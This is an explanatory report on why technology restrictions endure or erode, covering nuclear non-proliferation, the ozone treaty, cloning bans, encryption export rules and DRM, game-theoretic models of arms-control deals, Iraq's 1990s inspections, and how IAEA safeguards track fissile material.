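# Why some technology restrictions last and others collapse

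## What does it mean for a technology restriction to last?

A technology restriction is a law, treaty, licence rule or technical lock meant to stop or limit the making, spread or use of a technology. Governments write most of them, though companies also restrict their customers and scientists sometimes restrict one another. Some have lasted half a century, while others collapsed within a few years or formally remained in place while people ignored them. Five cases cover most of that range.

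Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the other members' nuclear plants. India, Israel and Pakistan built arsenals outside the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation*, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

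The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each government meets this commitment by restricting its own chemical firms. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

Human reproductive cloning means creating a child who is a genetic copy of another person. It became a realistic possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In January 1998, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty banning human cloning, and many countries passed their own laws against it.

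For decades the US government classed strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a munition. American companies needed a licence to export it. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules, letting companies sell retail encryption software almost anywhere after a one-time government review.

Film studios, music labels and publishers use digital rights management (DRM) software to limit what buyers can do with a file. In 1998 the US Congress outlawed bypassing DRM, with some exceptions, and trading in tools for doing so. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2001, and both rules apply to anyone with a computer.

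### Rule, behaviour and purpose

Saying that a restriction has lasted can mean that the rule is still in force, that behaviour is still restrained, or that the restriction has achieved its purpose. A rule can stay in force without restraining behaviour or achieving its purpose. The 1998 American law protecting DRM has been in force for more than a quarter of a century, but programs that strip the locks from DVDs have circulated since 1999, and people still copy films, music and books.

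A ban can remain in force while a country violates it. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then continued to develop them, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. States can also hold back without a treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes cases where they did so by tacit agreement. Some rules lapse after they have achieved their purpose. START I, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2009, long after both sides had made the cuts it required.

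Trouble at a treaty's meetings is weak evidence about whether the restriction is lasting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026, each time over a single regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The treaty remained in force throughout, and the number of nuclear-armed states stayed at nine, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

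In *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, Oran Young separates a regime's outputs (the regulations and institutions it creates) from its outcomes (changes in what people do) and from progress on the problem. He cites a study of 37 environmental regimes, or parts of regimes, in which 50% changed behaviour but only 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. So even a restriction that people obey may well fail to achieve its aim.

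Young also gives a formula for effectiveness:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the best outcome the parties could have reached together. Suppose that emissions of some gas would have been 100 units without a treaty, that 20 units would have been ideal, and that actual emissions are 40. Then E = (40 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.75, or three quarters of the possible improvement. NR is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world without the treaty. Young notes that some economists doubt even the ozone case, arguing that countries might have cut their CFC emissions voluntarily.

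Behaviour is the most useful of these measures for comparing unlike cases. A restriction can easily remain law without being obeyed, and its purpose is often vague or disputed, but it is usually possible to find out roughly how many people are doing what it forbids. Scharre and Lamberth also judge arms control by behaviour, calling an agreement successful when states are in fact restrained in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. They add that very few agreements have no violations, so a few violations do not make an agreement a failure.

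In this report, a restriction endures while the forbidden activity stays rare among those able to do it. It erodes when defecting becomes common, even if the rule remains in force. Defecting means doing what the restriction forbids, whether secretly, openly or after formally withdrawing from it. The restriction collapses when the authorities repeal it or when it no longer constrains most of those who could defect.

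### Did anybody want it?

One of Heninger's examples of restraint is that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers. That may be true, but a clone would take about eighteen years to grow up, and armies can recruit adults today. Unless some army wanted clones, their absence is not evidence that a ban works.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This definition excludes a firm that drops a product because it would lose money and a government that cancels a weapon because it would endanger its own troops.

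The group has investigated three cases so far, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out with rough values:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, here by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere) | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
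| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, for COVID-19 |

CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans appear on the same list, but only as plausible cases that nobody there has yet looked into.

These sums are enormous, but they can overstate the temptation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since the value was real but it is unclear who could have profited from it. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna much more.

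The geoengineering study shows how to correct for this by considering each actor separately. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of spraying at $1–10 billion a year. A large country would gain about $10 billion a year after costs, roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of the global gain. A coastal city threatened by rising seas could build levees for the same money or less, so it has no reason to spray. For a private oil company the gain looks marginal. The temptation was therefore real only for large countries and groups of countries. A broad group acting together would get most of the global gain, but its members would first have to agree on something controversial. A single large country would not need that agreement, but it would gain far less. Not everyone has resisted. In April 2022 a startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulfur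 dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*.

Matthijs Maas compiled a much longer list while working on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It has about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, though Maas says many of them still need much more investigation. He disputes the common belief that any useful technology will arrive sooner or later. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, holds a version of this belief. *Efficacy of AI Activism* quotes him as writing that, for general-purpose technologies, "proliferation is the default".

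In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay drawn from the project, Maas replies that this belief rests on skewed memory, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and tend to forget those that were never built. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb never went beyond a plan, and governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. Maas also writes that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

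One reader of the essay objected that some of these technologies may have been uneconomic. Maas had attributed the decline of the early electric car to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The reader found this deeply implausible, arguing that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until lithium-ion cells improved from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in the early 1990s to around 300. Another reader answered that the two explanations cannot be separated, because short range and the absence of a hand crank gave electric cars their feminine image. A separate objection was that many of the cases involve only one or two countries and so may not have delayed any technology worldwide.

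The objection is strong against electric cars, and probably against hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft too. It is weaker against the nuclear weapons programmes, because governments had already spent money on them. Maas accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases. He also warns of the opposite mistake, in which a state gives up a technology because of its dangers and historians later conclude that it would never have worked. Both mistakes are hard to rule out in individual cases, but it helps to have evidence from before the decision that somebody was ready to pay for the technology. Without that evidence, a list of 160 candidates shows that many technologies went unbuilt, but not how many of them anyone had to resist.

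### Five conditions, and how to tell high from low

Five conditions might explain why some restrictions last: verifiability, the number of capable actors, physical chokepoints, enforcement and the value of defecting. Each needs a test that does not depend on knowing the outcome, so the scores describe the situation around the time a restriction took effect. Later changes count separately. The cut-offs below are conventions, and cases that fall between them score as middling.

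| Condition | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Outsiders would probably catch the smallest breach that matters before the violator had finished, even at a hidden site | Outsiders would probably find out afterwards or never |
| Number of capable actors | More than 1,000 states, firms, groups or people could do the restricted thing within five years without help | Fewer than 50 could |
| Physical chokepoint | Every known route requires an item that ten or fewer suppliers make, or that only a large dedicated plant can produce | Goods on open sale are enough |
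| Enforcement | Most detected violators suffered a serious penalty, such as prison, loss of a licence or trade sanctions, within five years | Most suffered a trivial penalty or none |
| Value of defecting | Actors were already spending heavily on the technology, and no permitted alternative did the job nearly as well for a similar cost | A permitted alternative did nearly as well, or nobody had spent much |

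Verifiability is how reliably others can find out whether a party is complying. Deciding how much reliability is enough is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. Daley asks how large a breach of any future limit on AI training inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. These questions apply equally to older technologies.

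Inspectors need to discover a violation while there is still time to respond, so nuclear inspectors compare two periods. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines both. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Detection time is the longest that inspectors may take to notice that the material is gone. Inspectors also have to look for hidden sites. The IAEA says it started checking in the 1990s whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, because undeclared material and activities had been discovered in some states.

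A treaty's text shows how much checking the parties agreed to, but not whether a breach would be detected or whether anyone wants to commit one. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the texts of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access for inspectors and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by its successor New START (56.84), a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82 and the Antarctic Treaty 17.35. Yet both START treaties have expired and the United States withdrew from the other two, while the Antarctic Treaty is still in force and Young counts the Antarctic regime among the clear successes.

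A capable actor is a state, firm, group or person with the skill and means to do the restricted thing. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree, and the same logic applies to companies and individuals. "Without help" means without another actor's deliberate assistance. A program that anyone can download counts as part of the downloader's own means, so millions of actors can copy films without help.

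A physical chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or facility that everyone who wants a technology must obtain. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large plant. Encryption has no such chokepoint because it runs on an ordinary computer.

Enforcement covers the penalties that follow detected defection and how likely they are to be applied. The best evidence is how past violators were treated, so if nobody is known to have broken a restriction, its enforcement score should be "unknown", however severe the penalties written into law. A restriction can last despite weak enforcement. Young observes that the lack of a world government matters little where the parties to an agreement have no incentive to cheat.

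The incentive to break a restriction is the value of defecting, meaning what an actor gains by breaking it, compared with the best permitted alternative and before any penalty. Scharre and Lamberth, reviewing earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, report that both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will give it up. The value of defecting depends heavily on the alternatives, as the coastal city with its levees shows. Estimates of it have to rest on what people spent and bought beforehand. If we inferred that a technology was worthless because nobody broke the ban, every untested restriction would look easy to maintain, and that mistake is most tempting with cloning.

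## When does breaking a shared restriction pay?

A government can badly want a forbidden weapon but not pursue it, because it expects to lose more than it would gain by trying. Two formal theories describe when this happens. The first covers a deal between two rivals, each of whom has difficulty finding out whether the other is cheating. The second covers a treaty among many countries, where everyone can see who is cheating but it is hard to keep enough members in the treaty.

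### A deal between two rivals

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to avoid the expense of an arms race. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2% of its output. If two rivals could foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could agree to that outcome at the start and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to let their rivals' inspectors go wherever they like.

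Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it, which bargain over some dispute period after period. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the watcher either tolerates this or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Under a deal, the first state holds back and the watcher gives it better terms in the dispute. If the watcher catches it cheating, the better terms stop and both sides behave as they would without a deal.

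In each period the first state can cheat by secretly spending money on arms. If the attempt succeeds immediately, the state becomes stronger and can demand much more. If it fails, the watcher may notice, and the state could lose the better terms it gets under the deal. The deal survives only if the expected loss from cheating, including the money spent, is at least as large as the expected gain.

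When the watcher has only its own spies and satellites to go on, a deal is viable if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a payoff in the next period is worth now, as a fraction below 1 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds |
| τ | Chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
| S | Surplus from the deal: what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict |
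| k | Cost of one period's attempt |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it is newly armed |
| V | What it can expect if the watcher catches and punishes it |

The right-hand side is the temptation, or the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected loss. S is the largest reward the watcher could offer, because if it gave away any more it would be better off with no deal. The arming state loses that reward if the watcher detects a failed attempt, which has probability τ(1 − λ). It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength at once to bargain with it.

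Several of the five conditions have counterparts in the model. Verifiability corresponds to τ. A physical chokepoint makes arming slower and more expensive, which lowers λ and raises k. W − V is close to the value of defecting, though it measures the gain relative to being punished, not relative to the best permitted alternative. Enforcement is represented by V and the threat to withdraw S. The model leaves out the number of capable actors because it has only two states.

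These numbers are illustrative. Suppose everything the two states are arguing over is worth 1 per period, which adds up to 20 over the whole future when δ = 0.95. Let λ = 0.2, k = 0.2, S = 3 and W − V = 10. The temptation is then −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.7, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 3 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.57 + 2.28τ. The two are equal when τ is about 0.50, so the watcher has to catch about half of all failed attempts.

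| Example | W − V | S | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | about 0.50 |
| Arming brings a bigger gain | 14 | 3 | about 0.83 |
| Bigger gain, and the deal saves less | 14 | 2 | no rate is enough |

In the last row the temptation is 2.46, while the expected loss reaches only 1.90 even if the watcher detects every attempt. Coe and Vaynman's original model assumes that each period is short, so that k and λ are small and the watcher can react before much arming has happened. Under that assumption, some detection rate below 100% is always enough, provided that monitoring has no military side effects. The last row departs from the assumption by giving the cheat a one-in-five chance of success before anybody can respond. If the periods were half as long, with λ and k at 0.1 and δ at about 0.975, a detection rate of about 0.61 per period would be enough. The frequency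 of monitoring therefore matters as much as the chance of detection each time. Nuclear inspectors use the same reasoning when they compare detection time with conversion time.

A large W − V also explains why a ban can be harder to police than a cap. One secret bomb changes the balance of power far more when the limit is zero than when it is a hundred, so a ban requires closer monitoring.

The original model lets only one side arm, but in most arms races both sides do. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor each other, so the surplus has to outweigh both temptations combined. If both states in the illustrative example had a W − V of 10, a surplus of 3 would no longer support a deal at any detection rate. A surplus of 5 would support one if each side detected about 64% of the other's failed attempts.

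### When inspectors learn too much

If spies and satellites do not detect enough, the arming state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. If inspections had no other effect, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is because, under perfect monitoring, the watching state learns of any cheating immediately and responds exactly as well, or as badly, as it would have with no deal. The deal leaves it no worse off militarily and saves both sides money.

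But inspectors checking a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, how weak its other forces are, or whom to recruit as a spy. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting side, but not so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

They express the limit as a further inequality. Write A for what the watcher could expect from a conflict begun after its inspectors have been at work. The deal then also needs

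1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the sum of what each state could get by abandoning the agreement. The arming state could take the current period's terms, expel the inspectors and start arming. The watcher could attack using what it had learned. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will satisfy both states.

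To put numbers on this, suppose that in the first example a war fought now would give the watcher 13 and the arming state 4, so that fighting would destroy 3 of the 20. Suppose too that the arming state could expect 14 once armed. Working through the inequality gives a ceiling for A of about 14.2. Inspections may improve the watcher's prospects in war from 13 to 14.2 and no further. If the inspections needed for adequate detection would push them to 15, there is no deal, even though both states would like one. (The detection condition still applies as well, with S and V recalculated for a war fought after inspections.)

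The severity of the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets depends partly on what the agreement limits. Plants that make nuclear bomb material are large, few and slow, so inspectors need to visit only a handful of places. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do on any of its military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to those bases. Inspections also reveal much more about a secretive state whose army runs its plants than about one with a free press and civilian-owned plants.

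### Iraq in the 1990s

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN body, UNSCOM, inspected the others. Iraq destroyed its stocks and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end these programmes, which were no longer running. Both governments would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States did not invade.

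Coe and Vaynman explain the lack of a deal with their two conditions. Iraq's temptation was high because it had owned chemical and biological weapons, had come close to a nuclear one, and still had the scientists, so a new attempt might have succeeded quickly. American intelligence could not be relied on to detect one. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept most of its biological programme hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel in 1995. When American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Only very intrusive inspections would have shown whether it was.

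Those inspections threatened Saddam personally. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

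*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter also based on the captured Iraqi records, argues instead that Iraq held back mainly because its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam was already complaining in August 1991 that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraqi officials feared that each new admission would bring more punishment, so they declared only what they thought the inspectors already knew. The chapter also attributes some of this behavior to fears for the regime's survival, mostly after 1998, by which time the Clinton administration had made it known that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power.

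The obstruction at palaces and security offices supports Coe and Vaynman's account, but the incomplete declarations of 1991 to 1995 fit the other explanation better, because Iraq was concealing past programmes as well as protecting Saddam's bodyguards. That explanation also points to a gap in the model, which assumes that the watcher can deliver the reward it promises. S deters cheating only if that is true. If Saddam expected no relief regardless of what he did, the left-hand side of the first inequality was close to zero and better detection could not have helped.

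Another problem for Coe and Vaynman is that Iraq stopped arming without a deal, whereas in their model a state without a deal keeps arming. *Sanctions with Inspectors* counts Iraq as a nonproliferation success because sanctions and the threat of force had worked, although the governments applying them did not realise it. The restriction on Iraqi weapons was holding in practice when the United States went to war over it.

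### Warships, missiles and ways round the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit other kinds of weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties capped the ships' size, guns and total tonnage without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that such ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The treaties restrained naval spending for over a decade, until political change in Germany and Japan brought them down.

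Only inspectors could have checked compliance with limits on armies and air forces, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. (Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines this problem across many weapons technologies.) Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of its navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned how low the stocks were, it would have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

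The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles overcame the same problem by redesigning the inspections. The missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the permitted ones. Both governments judged that this would catch enough violations, though not all.

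Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways around the trade-off. A neutral body could inspect the state and report only whether it was complying, though a rival can infiltrate such a body, as happened with UNSCOM. Better satellites raise τ without inspectors entering the country. They made possible a Soviet-American agreement on long-range missiles in the 1970s, after a similar attempt had failed in 1964.

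The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases rather than sampling them. They support their account with records of what officials thought at the time. These records are better evidence than the outcomes alone, but several of the officials had other reasons for refusing inspectors.

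### How many countries can hold a treaty together?

Most restrictions need more than two parties. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) asks how many countries a treaty can keep when no court or police force can make them join.

In the simplest version of his model, each country decides whether to act, for example by giving up a polluting chemical. Acting costs the country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. Because c is larger than b, no country gains by acting alone. If enough countries act, all of them gain, but each would gain more by leaving it to the others. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma, and they call a country that benefits without acting a free rider.

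Countries first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, and they act only if the group gains from it. Countries outside the treaty decide individually and never act. A group of n members gains from acting when nb exceeds c, and Barrett shows that a stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition.

Suppose there are ten countries, with c = 10 and b = 3. Each member gets 3 for every country that acts, minus its own cost of 10.

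| Countries acting | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | none outside |

Three members would lose by acting, so they would not act and everybody would get nothing. Four members gain 2 each. If one of the four left, the remaining three would stop acting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so each member stays. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out, so the treaty stops at four members. The ten countries together receive 80, compared with 200 if all had acted.

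In Barrett's model, the limit is still four countries even when they meet repeatedly and can punish free-riders. Game theorists have long known that any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening never to cooperate again with a cheat. But Barrett argues that governments can renegotiate, so they will carry out a punishment only if they prefer it to forgiving the offender. In his version, a cheat makes amends by acting while the others take a turn at not acting, which gives each of the others a payoff of 3. With four countries in the treaty, returning to full cooperation would give them 2 each, so they would rather punish. With five, it would give them 5 each, so they would rather forgive, and a country that knows this isn't deterred from cheating. Barrett proves that no other strategy does better.

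The number of countries a treaty can hold depends on the ratio of c, the cost to a country of complying, to b, the benefit its compliance gives each country, itself included. With c = 4 and b = 3, a treaty can hold only two countries. With c = 149 and b = 1, it can hold 150, about the number of countries in the world in 1984. But in that second case each of the 150 gains just 1, for a total of 150. In the first case, 150 countries acting together would gain 66,900, but the treaty can hold only two of them. Barrett concludes that treaties tend to hold everyone only when there is little to gain from full participation.

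This makes it less reassuring that countries nearly always comply with the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes took the record to show that international law works without sanctions. Others replied that governments sign only what they would have done anyway. To test whether the disagreement matters, Barrett assumed that every member always complies, and the limit in the simple version above did not change. The reason, according to Barrett (1999) in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, is that a member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the treaty will also deter it from cheating. He adds that governments can get every country to sign by asking very little of each, so a treaty with universal membership and perfect compliance may be restraining almost nobody.

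A treaty can hold more countries if its members can withhold something from outsiders, as the ozone treaty did with trade in CFCs. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models a treaty whose members put tariffs on everyone outside it. If outsiders may retaliate, the tariffs can at best create a situation in which each country wants to join only if enough others do, which can end with every country in the treaty or none. In the paper's laboratory experiment, groups voted on whether to link trade to a shared benefit. Groups that needed a majority to create the link tried it less often than groups that needed only one vote, but they were more likely to end up cooperating and were better off overall.

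### Where the assumptions break

Both theories treat a state as a single decision-maker, which Iraq was not. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, finds that Saddam's government struggled throughout the period to get subordinates to reliably do what it wanted, and some of them feared that even an authorised disclosure would anger him. Such a government may decide to comply and still fail to prove its compliance. With the missile treaty, by contrast, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled them, which made an agreement possible.

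The theories also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. American officials in the 1990s did not understand how much Saddam feared the inspectors, and he could not tell what would satisfy them. Even when both sides know that a deal would benefit them, each may hold out for a larger share of the benefit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. Coe and Vaynman avoid the problem by having one state make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The countries in Barrett's model are identical, so they have nothing to haggle over, but real countries differ enormously in how much they lose under a restriction.

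The two theories only partly account for norms. Barrett's result still holds if every government feels bound to obey the treaties it has signed, but he points out that no norm obliges a government to sign. Neither theory explains how a weapon might become so repugnant that a state stops wanting it. That change would lower W in Coe and Vaynman's model, which takes W as given.

Domestic lobbies cause more trouble. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks can block arms control only because the trade-off rules out inspections that would satisfy them. That may be true of weapons, but it is less convincing for industrial products, where a restriction that costs the country little may ruin one industry, which will spend heavily to defeat it. Barrett's c doesn't capture this because it is a single figure for the whole nation.

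Another weak point is Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a newly armed state reveals its weapon at once, but the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme hidden. If a state could benefit just as much from a secret weapon, the first λ would drop out of the inequality. In the illustrative example, the detection rate needed would then rise from about 0.50 to about 0.75.

Film copying is the extreme case. It succeeds almost every time, costs next to nothing, and gives the copier no reason to announce it. With λ close to 1, hardly any attempts fail, so a watcher has almost nothing to detect beforehand, and the expected loss in the model is close to zero however large S is. A studio can still sue afterwards, but the model doesn't include lawsuits.

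Barrett's theory fits film copying no better, and he warns against applying it to anyone but states. Courts can enforce contracts between firms, and governments can impose rules on their own citizens, so neither arrangement has to enforce itself. For the same reason, the theory doesn't cover American software companies under export controls. Film copiers also never negotiated anything. Each of the four countries in the example stays in the treaty because the other three would stop acting if it left, but one viewer copying a film doesn't change what anyone else does.

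## How well have controls on fissile material held?

The core of a nuclear bomb is a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Both are fissile, which means their atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, which split other atoms. Making these materials is much harder than designing a simple bomb around them. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design. The plants that produced the uranium and plutonium took about four fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget.

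### Why the material is the bottleneck

Mined uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile kind. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier. The usual way to separate them is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine changes the mixture very little, so operators enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, by connecting hundreds or thousands of machines in series and in parallel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%.

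The effort does not rise in step with these percentages. Engineers measure it in separative work units, using the formula

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, the formula gives these results:

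| Enrichment of the product | Work per kg of uranium-235 in the product | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 units | 67% |
| 20% | 192 units | 89% |
| 60% | 209 units | 97% |
| 90% | 214 units | 100% |

Enriching natural uranium to the level used in ordinary reactor fuel is two thirds of the work of making bomb material. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge does roughly one unit a year, so producing that amount in a year would take over 5,000 of them.

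Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reactor produces roughly one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so a small 25-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year makes about 7.5 kilograms a year. The plutonium is in the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Extracting it, called reprocessing, requires a plant that dissolves the fuel behind thick shielding.

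Other ways to enrich uranium also need a dedicated plant. A country could buy or steal the finished material, but someone must first have made it. Fissile material therefore scores high on the physical chokepoint condition.

The IAEA measures its task in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, but a bomb can be made with less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is enough. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group,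 argued for cutting the thresholds to about an eighth, which would make every inspection target much harder to meet.

### What inspectors can check

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, and a member can withdraw on three months' notice. A country can therefore build most of what it needs for a bomb legally, under inspection, and then leave.

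The oldest safeguard is bookkeeping. Plant operators report how much nuclear material they hold, and inspectors take their own measurements to check the reports. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Records and measurements of nuclear material almost never match exactly at plants that handle liquids and powders, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each, even if the operator is honest. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a shortfall of about 200 kg that had built up over a quarter of a century at its Tokai reprocessing plant. Officials attributed it mainly to plutonium in waste and to overestimates of how much the fuel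 had contained. Accounting works much better for countable items, such as fuel rods.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. If they lose access to the seals and cameras, they lose what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge and have to re-establish the whole inventory.

In the mid-1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency added environmental sampling to its inspections. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories look for individual particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their composition. Enrichment plants release microscopic dust that is very hard to clean up, so a swipe can show that somebody handled highly enriched uranium in a room where the state declared none.

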